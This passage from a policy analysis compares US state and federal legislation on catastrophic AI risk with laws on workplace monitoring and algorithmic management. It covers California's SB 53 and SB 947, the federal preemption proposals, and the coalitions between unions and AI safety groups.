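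Totals also mix bills with opposite aims. Khan and Bernhardt found dozens of bills that would let companies put driverless vehicles on the road. These bills affect workers but hardly protect them. One proposal can also appear under several bill numbers. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists an Illinois proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as failed, although a bill with that name became law as SB 315.

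Steptoe's tracker covers both issues in five states, California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. Sorted by subject, its entries as of June 16, 2026 include eight proposals mainly about frontier developers and severe harm, and 27 about AI in employment. Two of the eight, both parts of New York's RAISE Act, were already law, but none of the 27 was. The table adds Illinois's SB 315, which the tracker omits, and counts as law two listed bills that California enacted in September 2026.

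| Measure | Catastrophic risk | Workplace surveillance and algorithmic management |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI news articles, 27 countries, 2022 to 2024 | About 7% (existential risk only) | Within broader categories |
| Place among six themes, US survey, October 2025 | Last | Not a theme; jobs came first |
| Bills in the five states | 9 | 27, on any use of AI in employment |
| Of those, enacted by October 2026 | 3 | At least 2 |
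| States with laws | California, Illinois, New York | Notice of monitoring in Connecticut, Delaware, Maine and New York; wider limits in California |
| Who must comply | A handful of developers | Most employers in the state |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million to $3 million | $500 under California's 2026 laws; $3,000 under New York's notice law |

Frontier bills succeeded more often, which fits Khan and Bernhardt's remark. But the numbers are small, Steptoe chose which bills to include, and 16 of the 27 employment bills come from New York, 15 of which failed. Some of the 27 have little to do with monitoring, such as a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

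More states have laws on workplace monitoring than on AI safety, mainly because of notice laws that require little of employers. Connecticut went further in May 2026 with SB 5, which its governor signed despite CCIA's request for a veto. From October 2027, employers there must give notice when software is a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring, discipline or dismissal, according to LexisNexis.

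The $1 million fines for frontier developers are 2,000 times as large as California's $500 fines for employers, but the companies differ even more in size. A café with $1 million in annual revenue takes more than four hours to earn $500, while Anthropic earns $1 million in minutes. Small fines can also add up, as Amazon's did over warehouse quotas in 2024. California had no law on catastrophic AI risk until more than a year later.

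### One governor and both issues

California comes closest to a test of whether concern about catastrophic AI risk crowds out protection for workers, because one governor decided on both kinds of bill. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later vetoed SB 7, on software used to discipline and dismiss workers. A critic could take these decisions as a sign that it does.

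Vetoes are common enough to make that conclusion risky. Sheppard Mullin's *California’s 2024-2025 Legislative Session Closes with a Host of New Employment Laws* reports that of about 917 bills the legislature passed, Newsom signed 794 and vetoed 123, or 13%. If he had decided at random at those rates, he would have had about a 12% chance of signing SB 53 and vetoing SB 7. Bills that business groups oppose as strongly as they opposed SB 7 are probably vetoed more often than average, which makes the result even less surprising.

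The two issues look much more alike when 2024 and 2026 are included. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a demanding bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024 and signed a milder version, SB 53, in 2025. He also vetoed SB 7 in 2025 and signed a milder version, SB 947, in 2026. Much of the affected industry had opposed each vetoed bill.

Warnings of extinction were also far more prominent in 2026 than in 2025, yet the worker bills did better. In June, Marr (2026) reported in *California Workplace AI Bills Make the Short List* that bills on automated discipline, surveillance and AI job losses had each passed one chamber before a May deadline. Newsom signed SB 947 and AB 1883 that September, amid the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation.

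Two years in one state are enough to show that a government can pass worker protections during an alarm about extinction, but not to rule out that the alarm harmed workers. Between the two years, legislators narrowed the bills and union leaders threatened to withhold support from Newsom's possible presidential campaign. Either change could have outweighed a modest distraction. Perhaps the final law would have kept its protection for contractors if legislators had spent less of the year on other AI bills.

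A governor's signature is also a weak test of whether AI safety distracts from workplace surveillance, because signing one bill doesn't prevent a governor from signing another. Committee time and staff are more limited. The legislature passed both SB 53 and SB 7 in September 2025, but several bills restricting workplace surveillance tools stalled that session, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *September 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). Evidence that committees set those bills aside to make room for SB 53 would support the critics.

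Two other states fit the critics' account better. Illinois passed SB 315 in a session when bills on surveillance-based wages and on human review of public employers' automated decisions failed. New York finished its RAISE Act while a bill to restrict electronic monitoring failed. But Massachusetts had no frontier law, and its monitoring bill had still not moved past introduction by mid-June. Six of the eight frontier proposals in Steptoe's tracker also failed.

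### Why laws on monitoring come slowly

Legislators passed laws in 2025 to protect workers from AI, but most of these left employers free to manage their staff as they liked. Khan and Bernhardt list Illinois laws that barred AI from replacing mental health workers and community college faculty, and Oregon and California laws that barred it from posing as a licensed nurse in advertisements. If talk of extinction had crowded out workers' concerns in general, these bills should have had trouble passing too. Employer opposition better explains why the monitoring bills in particular failed.

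According to Khan and Bernhardt, the technology sector also objected to rules on automated decisions at California's privacy agency, which then adopted "significantly weakened" ones. Newsom later cited the agency's rules as a reason to veto SB 7. Companies that had helped to weaken the rules could therefore benefit twice, first from the weaker rules and then from the veto of a stronger bill.

The number of firms also matters. Suppose a frontier law costs ten developers $5 million a year each, or $50 million in total, while a law on automated dismissals costs 200,000 employers $1,000 each, or $200 million. Stigler's theory suggests that the ten developers would fight harder, since each has far more at stake. But the employers already belong to chambers of commerce and trade associations, which can oppose one more bill with little extra spending. They also have voters and donors in every legislator's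 district, as few AI developers do.

Laws on catastrophic risk have passed partly because they impose fewer new requirements than workplace bills do. SB 53 mostly required leading developers to do what they had already promised, while SB 7 would have made many employers send notices and review decisions for the first time. SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill that would have required much more than SB 53, failed. This explanation fits the outcomes on both issues without assuming that legislators were distracted.

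Union strength helps explain why California acted on emotion recognition and automated dismissal before most states. It can't be the whole explanation, because unions are also strong in New York, where the monitoring bill failed. Federal law already displaces many state rules on union organising, so a state that banned software for identifying organisers could expect a legal challenge. No comparable federal statute yet restricts state laws on frontier models, though the industry and the White House have been trying to change that.

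### The fight over federal preemption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium threatened laws on both catastrophic risk and automated management. In a letter to senators that June, the AFL-CIO (2025) and other unions warned that preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would block local responses to "worker surveillance and algorithmic firing", among other harms. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

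Supporters tried again that autumn, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In a second letter, the AFL-CIO (2025), on behalf of 64 unions, called it "outrageous" to reopen the question within months, and Congress left preemption out of the bill in December. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

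An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued throughout the dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each later step. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Butler's group replied that the commission had no authority to override state laws.

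Colorado had already retreated from a law about present harms. The 2024 law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including in employment, but Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices. Legislators had other reasons to reconsider it, but the case suggests that a lawsuit can help to weaken a protection without succeeding in court.

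CCIA's argument for a single national standard is mainly economic. CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on its assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption.

A better argument for national rules on frontier models is that a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. This applies much less to workplace monitoring, because employers already follow minimum wage rules that differ by state and could do the same with rules on dismissals.

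Representatives Obernolte and Trahan seemed to recognise the difference in their first draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. As written, federal rules would have overridden California's SB 53 but not SB 947.

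More than 100 organisations and individuals doubted that the distinction would hold. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), argued that companies often can't change how a model behaves without changing how they train it. Suppose a state barred employers from using call-scoring software that marks down workers for their accents. The software's maker might have to retrain it, and could then claim the state was regulating development. A court might reject the claim, but the letter warned that an attorney general with a small budget might never bring the case.

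The sponsors narrowed the bill before introducing it as the FRONTIER Act in July. It would still override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but not state rules for companies that use AI. This version mainly threatens state laws on catastrophic risk. Employers might still argue that a worker law really regulates developers, but that would be harder than under the June draft.

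On November 19 Trahan proposed a further change, to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Deciding which law protects people more could be difficult. For example, if a federal law required incident reports within five days and a state law required them within three but imposed smaller fines, each would be stronger in one respect. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January. That improves the prospects for a floor, although Trump could veto it.

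### Where unions and safety groups agree

Unions and AI safety groups both opposed preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI safety, published a letter by the American Federation of Teachers, Transportation Workers Union of America and Working Partnerships USA (2025) against preemption in the defence bill. The AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode signed the April 2026 letter on workers in federal AI law, and a later version added the Future of Life Institute. The signatories asked for federal protections that states could exceed, the approach Trahan took up in November.

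Unions and safety groups also both signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act. SEIU and the Communications Workers of America signed alongside the Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about catastrophe, and the AI Now Institute, which has criticised the industry's safety campaigns. The letter's examples ranged from biased hiring software to biological weapons. The groups would have had less reason to sign together if they had seen attention as a fixed quantity to fight over, though signing a letter takes little effort.

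Some union leaders have also adopted the warnings. In September 2026 Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), said that the danger of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity was "no longer the stuff of science fiction" (VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*). Her union had joined the Future of Life Institute's declaration on AI that spring, and in June she had put harm in workplaces first on her list of concerns. That ranking may reassure a critic who worries, after reading the headline, that a union that makes AI safety its priority could have less time for monitored workers.

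The alliance was weaker when Congress offered safety groups something they wanted. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, said "Hard no" to the June draft and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed the draft's preemption clause, but he praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that safety groups favoured the draft's audits, which the industry group NetChoice opposed.

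After the sponsors narrowed preemption in July, several of these groups viewed the bill more favorably. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the draft in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, later endorsed the new version. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more guarded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

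The narrower bill leaves state worker laws largely alone, so unions have less reason to fight it. But it does little of what the April letter asked for, because its duties fall on the developers of frontier models rather than on employers. Congress could pass it and still have no modern law on workplace monitoring. Safety groups would most plausibly leave unions behind by accepting a federal law on catastrophic risk and no longer pressing for one on work. They could instead use their influence with the bill's sponsors to ask for both.

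Unions have interests that could divide them from the safety movement. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported from the AFL-CIO's June convention that leaders wanted significant regulation of AI but also saw jobs for their members in building data centres. A slowdown in frontier development might reduce demand for them. An electrician with two years of work on a data centre could support strict limits on workplace monitoring and still oppose the slowdown that Amodei and Coxon want.
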